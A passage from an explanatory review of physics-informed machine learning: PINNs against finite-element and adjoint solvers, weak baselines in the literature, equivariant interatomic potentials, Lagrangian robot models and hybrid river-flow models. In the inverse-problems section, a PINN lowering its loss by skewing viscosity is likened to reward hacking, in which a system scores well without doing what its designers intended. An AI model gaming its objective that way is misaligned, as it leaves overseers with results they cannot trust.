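| Poisson, 3D | 10 to 1,000 times longer | PINN, or equal, in most cases | PINN |
| Allen–Cahn, 1D | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times longer | Similar for some larger networks | Finite elements |
| Schrödinger, 1D | About 100 times longer | Finite elements for the size of the wave, mixed for its components | Finite elements |
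| Schrödinger, 2D | 100 to 1,000 times longer | Finite elements | Finite elements |

The PINN did best on the three-dimensional Poisson equation, which can describe the steady distribution of heat in a solid. Once trained, it gave values at new points 100 to 1,000 times faster than the researchers could interpolate the finite-element solution. However, they suspect their interpolation code was inefficient, and they estimate that solving again with finite elements on each new grid would still probably take less time than training the PINN. On a version of Allen–Cahn with sharper boundaries between the phases, finite elements solved the equation, but no PINN came close to the solution. PINN training took no longer in three dimensions than in two, which suggests an advantage on problems with many dimensions, where grids become too large to compute on.

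### Inverse problems with noisy measurements

Jekic, Natsaridou and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems*, tested the PINN on the kind of problem it is supposed to suit, inferring a fluid's viscosity from noisy velocity measurements. The baseline combined finite elements with a standard optimiser that adjusted the viscosity after each simulation. They ran each method 30 times at each noise level. In the table, heavy noise has a standard deviation of 1, roughly as large as the velocities themselves. The errors are root-mean-square errors in the predicted velocities.

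| Problem | Error without noise, PINN / finite elements | Error with heavy noise, PINN / finite elements | Average run time, PINN / finite elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation, 1D | 0.0054 / 0.0065 | 0.45 / 0.19 | 110 seconds / 25 seconds |
| Taylor–Green vortex, 2D | 0.0004 / 0.0002 | 0.016 / 0.0013 | 6.6 hours / 11.2 hours |
| Taylor–Green vortex, 3D | 0.033 / 0.0025 | 0.051 / 0.013 | 10.8 hours / 19.9 hours |

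The PINN was more accurate than the baseline only in one dimension without noise, but it was faster in two and three dimensions. In three dimensions it also used far less memory, about 1.1 gigabytes in total, compared with nearly 2 gigabytes on each of the baseline's 55 processor cores. The baseline failed badly in about 20% of the three-dimensional runs, usually by staying near its first guess, while the PINN failed badly in fewer than 1%. Such failures are easy to spot and discard, and the baseline was otherwise much more accurate. More than a quarter of the PINN runs ended at the lowest viscosity the researchers allowed.

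Jekic and colleagues found two ways in which the equation term failed to filter out noise, even though noise does not obey the laws of fluid motion. In the one- and two-dimensional problems, training tended to push the viscosity below its true value, possibly because this made the equation penalty smaller. The equation was then wrong and fitted the data less well. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In the vortex problems, an automatic scheme for choosing the loss weights seems to have made fitting the noise lower the loss more than obeying the equation did, and the equation error grew very large. The validation error, which researchers normally use to decide when to stop training, did not reliably show when the estimate was at its best.

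The run times are less informative than the errors because the vortex baseline was fairly slow. It estimated how to change the viscosity by rerunning the simulation with slightly different values. *Adjoint Method versus Physics-Informed Neural Networks in PDE-Constrained Inverse Problems* (Zhang, Alla and Karniadakis, 2026) compares PINNs with a stronger baseline, the adjoint method. Karniadakis also co-wrote the 2019 PINN paper. The adjoint method runs the simulation once forwards and once backwards to find the direction of improvement for all the unknowns at once, however many there are. The study used the same equations and data for both methods, and matched the optimiser and the representation of the unknown where possible.

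| Problem | Unknown | Adjoint: error, time | PINN: error, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation, 1D | A force, stored as 64 grid values | 0.15%, 268 s | 0.16%, 69 s |
| Burgers' equation, 1D | The same force, stored as a small network | 0.03%, 1,107 s | 0.01%, 195 s |
| Flow through porous rock, 2D, 1% noise | A map of permeability | 29%, 2 s | 27%, 196 s |
| Allen–Cahn, 3D | A reaction law, stored as a small network | 0.08%, 5,825 s | 0.39%, 410 s |
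| Flow past a cylinder, 2D | One viscosity | 0.7%, 1,722 s | 6.8%, 196 s |

The adjoint method was about 100 times faster on the porous rock, where the flow is steady and there is no history to simulate. The difference in error there is within the variation between runs, because noise of 1% or more limited both methods equally. Without noise, the adjoint error was 9% and the PINN error 19%. The PINN was faster on every problem that changes over time, because each adjoint step has to simulate, store and retrace the whole history. However, the PINN was much less accurate on the Allen–Cahn and cylinder problems.

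Zhang and colleagues recommend the adjoint method when the unknown is a single number or a coarse grid, and PINNs when the unknown is a network or the simulation is long or high-dimensional. Their run times fit this advice only loosely, since the PINN was also faster when the unknown was a 64-value grid or a single viscosity. Their best method uses a PINN to make a rough estimate and the adjoint method to refine it. On the Allen–Cahn and cylinder problems, this reached full adjoint accuracy with about 45% of the usual computation, including the PINN's training.

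Much of the PINN's improvement came from the optimiser. On Burgers' equation, replacing SSBroyden, a second-order method, with Adam made the error 51 times larger and the run nine times longer. SSBroyden's memory use grows with the square of the number of weights, from 11 megabytes for the 1,153 weights in that test to 80 gigabytes for 100,000. The gain therefore does not extend to large networks.

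### Weak baselines

Most claims that machine learning solves equations faster than conventional methods rest on less careful comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, call a baseline weak if it breaks either of two rules for a fair comparison: researchers must compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal run time, and the conventional method must be an efficient one for that equation.

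They then searched for every article that used machine learning to solve an equation from fluid mechanics or a related field and compared its speed, or some proxy for speed, with that of a standard numerical method. They left out PINNs, because researchers already knew that standard methods beat them on forward problems. Many of the remaining methods train a network on a conventional solver's output to replace all or part of that solver. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse and two had similar or mixed results.

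Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Two more possibly did, and 14 appeared to use a strong one. McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

Breaking the equal-accuracy rule can inflate a network's speed advantage. Suppose a fine-grained simulation in two dimensions takes 1,000 seconds, and a network imitates it with a 1% error in one second. The network looks 1,000 times faster. But doubling the grid spacing leaves a quarter as many cells and often allows time steps twice as long, so it can cut the run time by a factor of eight. Three doublings would bring it down to about two seconds. If the coarse simulation is also within 1% of the truth, the network is only about twice as fast. Speed comparisons also usually leave out the computation needed to generate the training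 data and train the network.

McGreivy and Hakim reran the comparisons in ten articles with stronger baselines, and the conventional method performed better in seven. The most cited article, by Li and colleagues, had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which fell to seven times. A method by Kochkov and colleagues went from 80 times faster than the baseline to slightly slower, and one by Wang and colleagues went from 1,000 times faster to 10 times slower.

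The reruns focused on well-known articles about one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, where conventional methods are probably at their best, so results could differ for complicated geometries. Selective publication also biases the literature. In a random sample of the wider literature, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results, of which 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. A published claim that a learned solver is more efficient than an explicit one is therefore weak evidence unless the paper reports the accuracy of both solvers and how the researchers chose the explicit one.

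### Finding unstable singularities

The strongest case for PINNs is the search for unstable singularities in fluid flow, which conventional simulation handles badly. A singularity is a point where a solution's velocity or gradient becomes infinite in a finite time, and whether the equations of fluid motion can produce one from a smooth start is a famous mathematical question. Numerical searches had mostly found stable singularities, which still form if the starting conditions change slightly. An unstable one requires exact conditions, so even rounding errors can divert a simulation away from it as the simulation steps forward in time. A PINN can avoid this problem by fitting the whole solution at once.

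*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) reported the first systematic discovery of new families of unstable singularities. For two solutions of the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos equation, a simplified model of fluid motion, the accuracy was close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic, about 16 significant digits. Errors of several percent are therefore not inherent to PINNs.

This is an argument about capability more than efficiency, because the PINNs were not replacing a conventional solver that could already do the job. It is also unclear whether the network is essential. ODIL, a method from Karnakov and colleagues, also minimises an equation's residual, but adjusts values on a grid instead of a network's weights. *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (October 2026) searches for singularities with numerical grids that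 adapt to the solution.

### What people can read in a PINN

People can read the equation in a PINN's loss, but training stores the solution in weights they cannot interpret. A finite-element solution is also a long list of numbers, but each one has a stated meaning, such as the temperature at one point on the rod. Changing that number changes the temperature near that point, whereas changing one weight in a PINN can change the temperature along the whole rod and at every moment.

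People can check a PINN without understanding its weights by computing the residual at points not used in training. They can check a network trained only on examples this way only if they also know the equation. But a small residual does not guarantee the right answer. A perfectly steady flow past a cylinder also satisfies the equations of fluid motion, even at speeds where a real flow would shed vortices. Chuang and Barba recognised their PINN's failure because they already knew what the flow should look like.

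Inverse problems can produce results that are more useful to people, because the answer may be a single number with a physical meaning. Jekic and colleagues took the viscosity that each PINN had estimated, discarded the network's flow field, and ran a finite-element simulation with that viscosity. With heavy noise, the error fell from 0.051 to 0.010 in three dimensions and from 0.45 to 0.15 in one dimension, where the result was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. The viscosity was often more valuable than the network's flow field, and the explicit solver made better use of it than the network did. When the unknown is a function, such as the Allen–Cahn reaction law, training stores that in weights too. People can plot the Allen–Cahn law because it depends on a single variable, but a law with ten variables would be much harder to inspect.

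## Symmetries and conservation laws built into the network

A PINN satisfies its equation only approximately, because the equation is one term in the loss. Researchers can instead design a network that satisfies a law whatever its weights are. The most direct tests of whether this saves data and computation come from networks that predict the forces between atoms, where the law is a symmetry. Researchers have also built the equations of mechanics into some networks for robots.

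### Forces between atoms

An interatomic potential takes the type and position of every atom in a molecule or material and returns the energy $E$. The force on atom $i$ follows from how the energy changes as that atom moves:

$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i}$$

A simulation moves the atoms a tiny step according to these forces, recalculates the forces and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond, but many interesting processes take nanoseconds or longer, so simulating them takes millions of steps, as Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025) note in *Orb-v3*. Quantum calculations are too slow to repeat that many times, so researchers train networks to imitate them.

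Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and turns the forces with it. For any rotation $R$, a correct potential therefore satisfies

$$E(Rx) = E(x), \qquad F(Rx) = R\,F(x)$$

The first property is called invariance and the second is called equivariance. An ordinary network that takes coordinates as input has neither built in, so it has to learn them, usually from randomly rotated copies of the training molecules. This technique is called data augmentation.

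An equivariant network gives each atom some arrows (vectors) as well as ordinary numbers. In EGNN, one of the simplest designs, a layer updates atom $v$'s arrow $X_v$ using its $n$ neighbours:

$$X_v' = X_v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_u w_{uv}\,(X_u - X_v)$$

A small network calculates each $w_{uv}$ only from lengths and ordinary numbers, which rotation does not change. Rotating the molecule therefore rotates every difference $X_u - X_v$ but leaves every $w_{uv}$ the same, so the sum rotates too. This holds for any weights and any number of layers.

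Arrows capture direction but not finer angular patterns, such as six neighbours arranged along three perpendicular axes. High-order networks add features with $2\ell+1$ components, where $\ell$ is the angular order. An ordinary number has $\ell = 0$, an arrow has $\ell = 1$, and higher orders describe finer patterns. To combine two features, most of these networks use a Clebsch–Gordan product, a multiplication with fixed coefficients that make the result rotate correctly. In a straightforward implementation, the computation this product requires grows as the sixth power of the highest order, according to *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026). Doubling the highest order then takes 64 times as much computation, or eight times as much with more efficient schemes.

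NequIP was an influential network of this kind. Creed and colleagues reproduce its learning curves for simulated water. The versions with vector or higher-order features had lower force errors than the version with only scalar features ($\ell = 0$), and their errors fell faster as the training set grew. If symmetry only multiplied the effective number of training examples by a constant, the curves would have had the same slope.

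### An advantage that grows with scale

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) measured these slopes for training compute as well as data. They trained on 34 million molecules, containing about 920 million atoms, and tested on 27,000 others. Each network saw each training molecule once and learned to predict its energy and forces. They trained four architectures at many sizes and recorded the lowest error that each architecture reached for each amount of compute $C$. This error fell roughly as $C^{-\gamma}$, with a different $\gamma$ for each architecture.

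| Network | Geometric information | Exact rotation symmetry? | Compute exponent $\gamma$ | 100 times the compute divides the error by | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw coordinates of the line between neighbours | No | 0.142 | 1.9 | 130 times more |
| EGNN | Arrows | Yes | 0.173 | 2.2 | 55 times more |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles involving up to four atoms | Yes | 0.255 | 3.2 | 15 times more |
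| eSEN | Features up to order 4 | Yes | 0.403 | 6.4 | 5.6 times more |

The last two columns follow from the exponents. For example, $100^{0.142}$ is about 1.9 and $100^{0.403}$ is about 6.4. If these trends continue, the gap will keep widening, which is the opposite of what the Bitter Lesson would suggest. Below about $10^{16}$ operations, though, GemNet-OC is ahead of eSEN on the fitted curves.

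The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured GPU-hours instead of operations, even though equivariant networks often use GPUs less efficiently. A large difference between eSEN and the unconstrained network remained on a more varied dataset that included metal complexes and biomolecules. The difference also kept growing when they trained the networks on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, randomly rotating the molecules for the unconstrained network.

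However, exact symmetry explains only part of the ranking. EGNN and eSEN are both exactly equivariant, yet their exponents (0.173 and 0.403) differ much more than those of EGNN and the unconstrained network. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from richer geometric features, which the symmetric design makes possible. Theory does not explain the size of the effect either. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that rotational symmetry removes only three of the about $3n$ coordinates of a molecule with $n$ atoms.

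The experiments were also fairly small. Every model had to fit on one GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, which limited the largest eSEN to 3.7 million parameters and the largest unconstrained network to 79 million. The exponents describe models in these size ranges, and nobody knows whether they hold for much larger models.

### Why a symmetry penalty was not enough

An unconstrained network can also be trained towards symmetry through its loss, as a PINN is trained towards its equation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did this by adding five randomly rotated copies of each molecule and penalising errors on the copies too, but the compute exponent stayed at about 0.14.

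When researchers divide compute optimally between model size and data, the compute exponent is

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how fast the error falls with more parameters and $\beta$ how fast it falls with more data. The penalty raised $\beta$ slightly but lowered $\alpha$. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh suggest that the two changes cancelled, though they offer this as a hypothesis. The penalty also made each training step six times as expensive. At an exponent of 0.14, that corresponds to an error about 29% higher for the same compute.

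The difference plausibly arises because the penalty only supplies more examples. The network must still use weights and training steps to represent the same physics in every orientation, whereas an equivariant layer uses the same weights for all orientations from the start. Averaging the trained network's predictions over 32 rotations made its output more symmetric but reduced the error only slightly and left the parameter exponent unchanged.

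### Evidence for learning the symmetry

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict the next positions of three to ten simulated rigid objects as they fell and collided. The equivariant network was much better with little data and no augmentation, but the ordinary transformer matched it when the training data was randomly rotated and used for thousands of passes.

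Even with augmentation, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary transformer's at equal compute, between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ operations. Error fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.236 for the equivariant transformer and 0.268 for the ordinary one, and the confidence intervals overlapped. These estimates imply that the ordinary transformer would catch up at around $10^{27}$ operations, but that is too far beyond the measured range to be reliable. Both networks had some built-in structure, since they ignored the order of their inputs and forced each object to move as a rigid body.

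Orb-v3, a family of potentials from Orbital Materials, is stronger evidence that a network can do without built-in rotational symmetry. Its developers, Rhodes and colleagues, compared it with equivariant models on predicting how well materials conduct heat. This is a demanding test because heat conduction depends on second and third derivatives of the energy.

| Model | Built-in rotation symmetry? | Thermal conductivity error | Steps per second with 1,000 atoms |
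|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-OAM | Yes | 0.170 | Not given |
| SevenNet-MF-ompa | Yes | 0.317 | 3.5 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | Yes | 0.412 | 21.2 |
| Orb-v3, forces calculated from the energy | No | 0.210 | 28.1 |
| Orb-v3, forces predicted directly | No | 0.348 | 125.0 |
| Orb-v3, direct forces, at most 20 neighbours per atom | No | 0.668 | 216.5 |

Because the models were trained on different data, the table does not isolate the effect of symmetry. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that developers can relax such constraints if they have enough high-quality quantum data. Their main dataset had about 55 million structures. On an older dataset, the versions that predict forces directly overfitted. The researchers fixed this by training them on the predictions of a more structured version, which calculates forces from the energy.

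AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind, is also not equivariant. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers, and those of a system that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, found no benefit from equivariance and used data augmentation instead.

The evidence on transformers with even less chemistry built in is mixed. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained a plain transformer on raw atomic coordinates, it stopped improving early. But according to Creed and colleagues, Kreiman and colleagues successfully trained a transformer on the same collection of molecules, and its internal activity was partly consistent with Coulomb's law of electric attraction, which nobody had built in. The first transformer therefore probably failed more because of its particular training set-up than because of a general limit on transformers.

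Built-in symmetry can introduce misspecification when researchers limit the angular order to save computation. Abbott and colleagues showed this with MACE, an equivariant network. They trained it on one 64-atom gold crystal structure to predict quantities of orders up to 6, then tested it on 99 others. MACE generalised well up to the highest order in its own features. It could fit some higher orders by multiplying lower-order features together, but on new structures those predictions were often no better than a constant zero.

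Abbott and colleagues also trained PET, an unconstrained transformer, to predict molecules' electrical properties, magnetic shielding and electron density. PET matched or beat the published reference models and used less compute per prediction. Larger versions were more accurate and closer to exact symmetry.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measure efficiency at different stages. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, and Brehmer and colleagues, studied training, while much of Orb-v3's advantage is its speed after training. For a simulation with millions of steps, a fast model with slightly larger errors may be the better choice.

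Counting operations can also make equivariant networks look more efficient than they are. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, two models with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in training time. If the equivariant transformer were ten times slower, the ordinary one could use ten times the compute in the same time. At its exponent of 0.268, that would cut its error by a factor of 1.9 and almost eliminate the gap between them. Better software can remove some of this extra running time. Creed and colleagues report that OpenEquivariance, a library of optimised GPU code, runs equivariant operations more than ten times faster than the standard library.

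The unconstrained networks also differ. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic one with no pretraining, whereas Orb models first learn to remove noise from atomic structures. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say their compute results are therefore not directly comparable with Orb's. The tasks differ too, and an advantage in predicting molecular forces may not carry over to colliding objects or proteins. None of these experiments came close to the scale of language models. Brehmer and colleagues stopped at $10^{19}$ operations per model, about a millionth of what developers had used to train the largest language models of the time.

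In their June 2026 review, Creed and colleagues report that equivariant networks took most of the top places on the main benchmarks, and that one with only about 700,000 parameters rivalled much larger models. But they also found that the efficiency gains often disappear when researchers control for the extra parameters that equivariance adds. Some researchers work on both approaches. Several contributors to the PET study also worked on *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning* (Bigi, Domina and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that unconstrained models are very competitive when data are plentiful, then proposes a new design with built-in symmetry and a product that takes less computation.

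With tens of millions of training structures, the better choice depends on the software, the accuracy people need and how many predictions they will make.

### Conserving energy

Interatomic potentials can also build in a conservation law. If a network outputs only the energy and the software calculates forces from its slope, moving the atoms around any closed loop takes no net work. A simulation then conserves energy, apart from small errors due to the time steps. Predicting forces directly doesn't guarantee this, so atoms could gain a little energy on every loop.

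Predicting forces directly is faster because it avoids a backward pass through the network, but a model that does this can have low average error and still behave unphysically in simulations. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) found this in an earlier Orb model, which was more accurate than two energy-conserving models, partly because it had trained on more data. All four networks in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study also predicted forces directly, so their errors do not show how stable long simulations would be. Developers can combine the two approaches by pretraining a network to predict forces directly and then fine-tuning it to derive them from the energy.

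### Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks

For general mechanical systems, a Hamiltonian network learns a single function $H(q,p)$, the total energy for positions $q$ and momenta $p$. Hamilton's equations then give the motion:

$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

Along this motion, the energy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\,\dot q + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\,\dot p = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

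The network therefore conserves whatever energy function it has learned, even if that function is wrong.

A Lagrangian network uses positions and velocities, which are easier to work with for robots. The Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q^{T} M(q)\,\dot q - V(q)$$

The mass matrix $M$ describes how strongly the robot resists acceleration in each pose, and $V$ is its potential energy. Networks learn both, and the Euler–Lagrange equation turns them into an equation of motion:

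$$M\ddot q + C\dot q + G = Bu + F_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $C$ collects the effects of rotation and is computed from $M$, $G$ is gravity and is computed from $V$, $Bu$ is the push from the motors, and $F_{\text{ext}}$ is outside forces such as contact with the ground. To keep the kinetic energy positive, the mass network outputs a triangular matrix $Y$, and the software sets $M = YY^{T} + \varepsilon I$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. To predict the motion, the software solves for $\ddot q$, which requires inverting $M$ at every step.

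In *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds*, Kotecha, Shirwatkar and Kolathaya (2026) tested this on a four-legged robot with 12 motors. A plain network took about 4.5 seconds per training iteration. Their Lagrangian network took 17.5 seconds with a simplified mass matrix and 22 with full matrix inversion. Even the faster version therefore saves training time only if it needs less than about a quarter as many iterations as the plain network.

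The Lagrangian networks learned from fewer samples than the plain network. Over 60 million simulated steps, the plain network's loss remained well above theirs, and its errors grew faster when it predicted several steps ahead. But the losses are not strictly comparable, because the plain network predicted sensor readings while the Lagrangian networks predicted the robot's full state.

Better predictions did not always produce better walking. A Lagrangian planner called DeLaN earned the highest reward on all six simulated terrains, but it needed over 80 milliseconds per decision when planning 16 steps ahead. Kotecha and colleagues reduced this to 30 milliseconds by choosing the joint movements first and then calculating the torques required, which avoids inverting $M$. The faster planner scored higher than the plain network on 16-centimetre stairs (7.18 to 6.91), although the scores varied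 by more than 0.5 between runs. It scored lower than the plain network on slopes (8.67 to 9.20).

A second robot study found a similar trade-off. *Articulated-Body Dynamics Network* (Shin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) built the structure of a standard dynamics algorithm into the network that chooses a robot's actions. Information flows from the feet and hands towards the torso, just as the algorithm adds up the inertia of each limb. The network needed fewer samples than a plain one on most tasks, but there was little or no gain on the simplest. When the researchers made a simulated humanoid's torso 1.5 to 2 times heavier, the structured network kept 91% of its performance, compared with 78% for the plain network. But it took four to six times longer to train, or about twice as long with faster software.

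### What people can rely on, and what they can read

When a symmetry is built into a network, people know the network obeys it without having to test it. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored many models on rotational symmetry. Those with built-in symmetry all scored above 0.98, and most scored 1.000, while PET, Orb and another unconstrained family scored close to zero. The test is very strict, so a score near zero does not imply large errors. Domina and colleagues cite recent work in which the errors from imperfect symmetry were negligible compared with the models' other errors.

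Small violations matter more when other software assumes exact symmetry. One program for calculating thermal conductivity can save time by skipping measurements that a crystal's symmetry makes redundant. With this shortcut, the error of one Orb-v3 model rose from 0.222 to 0.868, while MACE's stayed at 0.412. Orb-v3's developers reduced the problem by penalising changes in energy under a tiny rotation, and the penalised model's error rose only from 0.232 to 0.365.

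Learned symmetry can also weaken on unfamiliar inputs. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that more data, larger models and better training increased the equivariance of image classifiers more than an architectural fix did. But the classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for images unlike the training data. A built-in symmetry holds for every input, even when the prediction is otherwise badly wrong.

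The guarantee still does not make the weights interpretable. Creed and colleagues describe current interatomic potentials, including equivariant ones, as largely black boxes. The same applies to Shin and colleagues' robot network, which follows the steps of a physical algorithm but replaces the actual inertias with learned numbers that have no physical units.

Named parts make a Lagrangian network look easier to interpret, and an engineer can inspect the mass matrix it predicts for any pose, but a part may not match the physical quantity it is named after. In the quadruped model, a flexible network predicts $F_{\text{ext}}$ from the robot's position and velocity. Adding the same extra force to both the gravity term $G$ and $F_{\text{ext}}$ leaves every predicted movement unchanged, so accurate predictions do not show that $G$ is actually gravity. Kotecha and colleagues report prediction errors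 and walking performance, but they do not compare the learned masses and energies with the robot's real ones.

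## Mechanistic models with learned parts

Any hybrid model can have the same problem as the Lagrangian robot network, where a part does not represent what it is named after. A hybrid model is a mechanistic model (one whose equations describe how a system works) in which some terms or parameters are learned through training. River-flow prediction is a good field for studying this problem because researchers have tested explicit, hybrid and end-to-end models on the same hundreds of catchments (areas of land that each drain to one point on a river).

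### A catchment as a bucket

Many hydrologists model a catchment as a set of buckets that fill with rain and drain into the river. With a single bucket, the stored water $S$, in millimetres averaged over the catchment, follows

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - E - Q, \qquad Q = \frac{S}{k}$$

where $P$ is rainfall, $E$ is evaporation, $Q$ is river flow and $k$ is a time constant in days. If the bucket holds 100 millimetres and $k$ is 20 days, the flow is 5 millimetres per day. Without rain or evaporation, it halves about every 14 days.

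HBV, a Swedish model from the 1970s, is more typical. *Beware of complexity bias* (Janssen and Yang, 2026) uses a version with five stores and 15 parameters. Its soil store passes on a fraction $(S_{\text{soil}}/S_{\text{max}})^\beta$ of the water that reaches it, so wetter soil produces more runoff. Such models conserve water but are only loosely physical. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) notes that they leave out the gradients that drive water through the ground.

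The usual end-to-end alternative is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It is a recurrent network, which reads the weather one day at a time and carries a memory forward. Each memory cell $c$ updates as

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t$$

In an LSTM, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new information $\tilde c_t$ enters. A bucket updated once a day follows $S_t = (1 - 1/k)\,S_{t-1} + P_t - E_t$, which has the same form with constant gates. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues point out this resemblance in *To bucket or not to bucket?* (2024). But an LSTM's gates change with the weather and its memory, and nothing forces its cells to represent water. In 2018 and 2019, Kratzert and colleagues showed that LSTMs trained on hundreds of catchments at once predict flow much better than bucket models.

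### Where the network goes

The simplest hybrid adds a learned correction to the output of a mechanistic model:

$$\hat Q_t = Q_t^{\text{mech}} + N_\phi(S_t, u_t)$$

Here $N_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$, and $u_t$ is the weather. The mechanistic model runs first, so training doesn't need to change it. However, the corrected flow may not conserve water.

Researchers can instead put a learned term inside the differential equation:

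$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - E - N_\phi(S, u)$$

The network now calculates the outflow in place of the outflow law, but the model still subtracts that outflow from the water in the bucket. Rackauckas and co-authors call equations of this kind universal differential equations.

In the design that hydrologists have studied most closely, the equations stay as they are and a network sets their parameters $\theta$:

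$$\theta_t = N_\phi(A, u_{1:t}), \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = f(S, u;\, \theta_t)$$

$A$ is the catchment's fixed attributes, such as its soil and slope. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) used this design with HBV in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*. They kept some parameters constant for each catchment and let others change daily. They also tried replacing HBV's runoff formula with a network, a daily-step version of the learned term.

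### Training through the solver

Nobody can measure the correct $k$ or the correct outflow term directly, so training has to work backwards from errors in the predicted flow. To do this, the software applies the chain rule to every step of the simulation. For the single bucket, the effect of $k$ on storage builds up as

$$\frac{\partial S_{t+1}}{\partial k} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial k} + \frac{S_t}{k^2}$$

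The last term is the effect of $k$ on today's outflow, and the term before it is the effect carried over from earlier days. In practice the software runs this calculation from the last day to the first, which gives the derivatives for all the network's weights in one pass.

The backward pass needs the state from every step, so the computer must store those states or recompute them. Storing them takes little memory for five buckets over two years, but much more for a simulator of the whole atmosphere such as NeuralGCM. For bucket models, gradients save a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues report that their group's earlier parameter network performed about as well as evolutionary search with orders of magnitude less computation. Janssen and Yang wanted the best possible fit when they calibrated HBV without gradients, and they needed around 100 runs of an evolutionary search on real data.

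Gradients can also shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. With $k = 20$, each day multiplies the carried-over effect by 0.95, so almost nothing remains after a year. That is harmless here because the water has drained away too. In a system where small differences grow by 5% per step, the same 365 steps multiply the effect by about 50 million, and a single training update can ruin the weights. Even the bucket becomes unstable if $k$ falls below half a day, because each daily step then removes more than twice the stored water. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues avoid this by keeping $k$ between 1 and 500 days.

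Thresholds can also prevent a model from learning a parameter. One HBV parameter controls fast surface flow and matters only when the upper store rises above a set level. If the store never reaches that level, the parameter's gradient is zero and training cannot improve it. Extreme values can leave gradients undefined. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) found that this happened in the driest Australian catchments, where one quantity became too small for the computer's number format. Xia fixed the problem by setting a minimum value.

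### Hybrids nearly match the LSTM

Hydrologists usually score predictions by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average flow. Feng and colleagues trained a hybrid model on 671 American catchments and tested it on later years. Its median NSE was 0.732, compared with 0.748 for an LSTM. With a different weather dataset, the hybrid scored 0.715 and the LSTM 0.722.

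The hybrid also estimated soil water, snowpack and evaporation, although its training data contained only river flow. However, it was more complex than a single HBV model. Xia points out that it averaged sixteen copies of HBV run in parallel, and that most of the gain came from this averaging. Letting parameters change daily added only 0.018.

### A nonsense model with good predictions

If a hybrid works because its mechanism is right, a wrong mechanism should make it worse. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this on 669 British catchments with three models: their standard model, SHM, which is a simplified HBV with five buckets; a model with one bucket; and NonSense, a deliberately implausible model in which rain enters the slow groundwater bucket first and reaches the soil last. They ran each model with fixed parameters, then with an LSTM that set its parameters every day.

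| Mechanistic part | Median NSE, fixed parameters | Median NSE, LSTM sets parameters daily | Hybrid's soil moisture, correlation with reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The LSTM alone scored 0.87. The single bucket made a better hybrid than the realistic model did. The NonSense hybrid beat the ordinary SHM in 60% of catchments.

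We can see how this happens from the single bucket's equation. If the bucket holds 100 millimetres and the network can set $k$ anywhere from 1 to 500 each day, the network can produce any flow between 0.2 and 100 millimetres per day. The equation limits the total water over time but hardly limits the flow on a given day. HBV's $\beta$ gives similar freedom. When the soil is half full, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 6 reduces the share of water passed on from 100% to under 2%.

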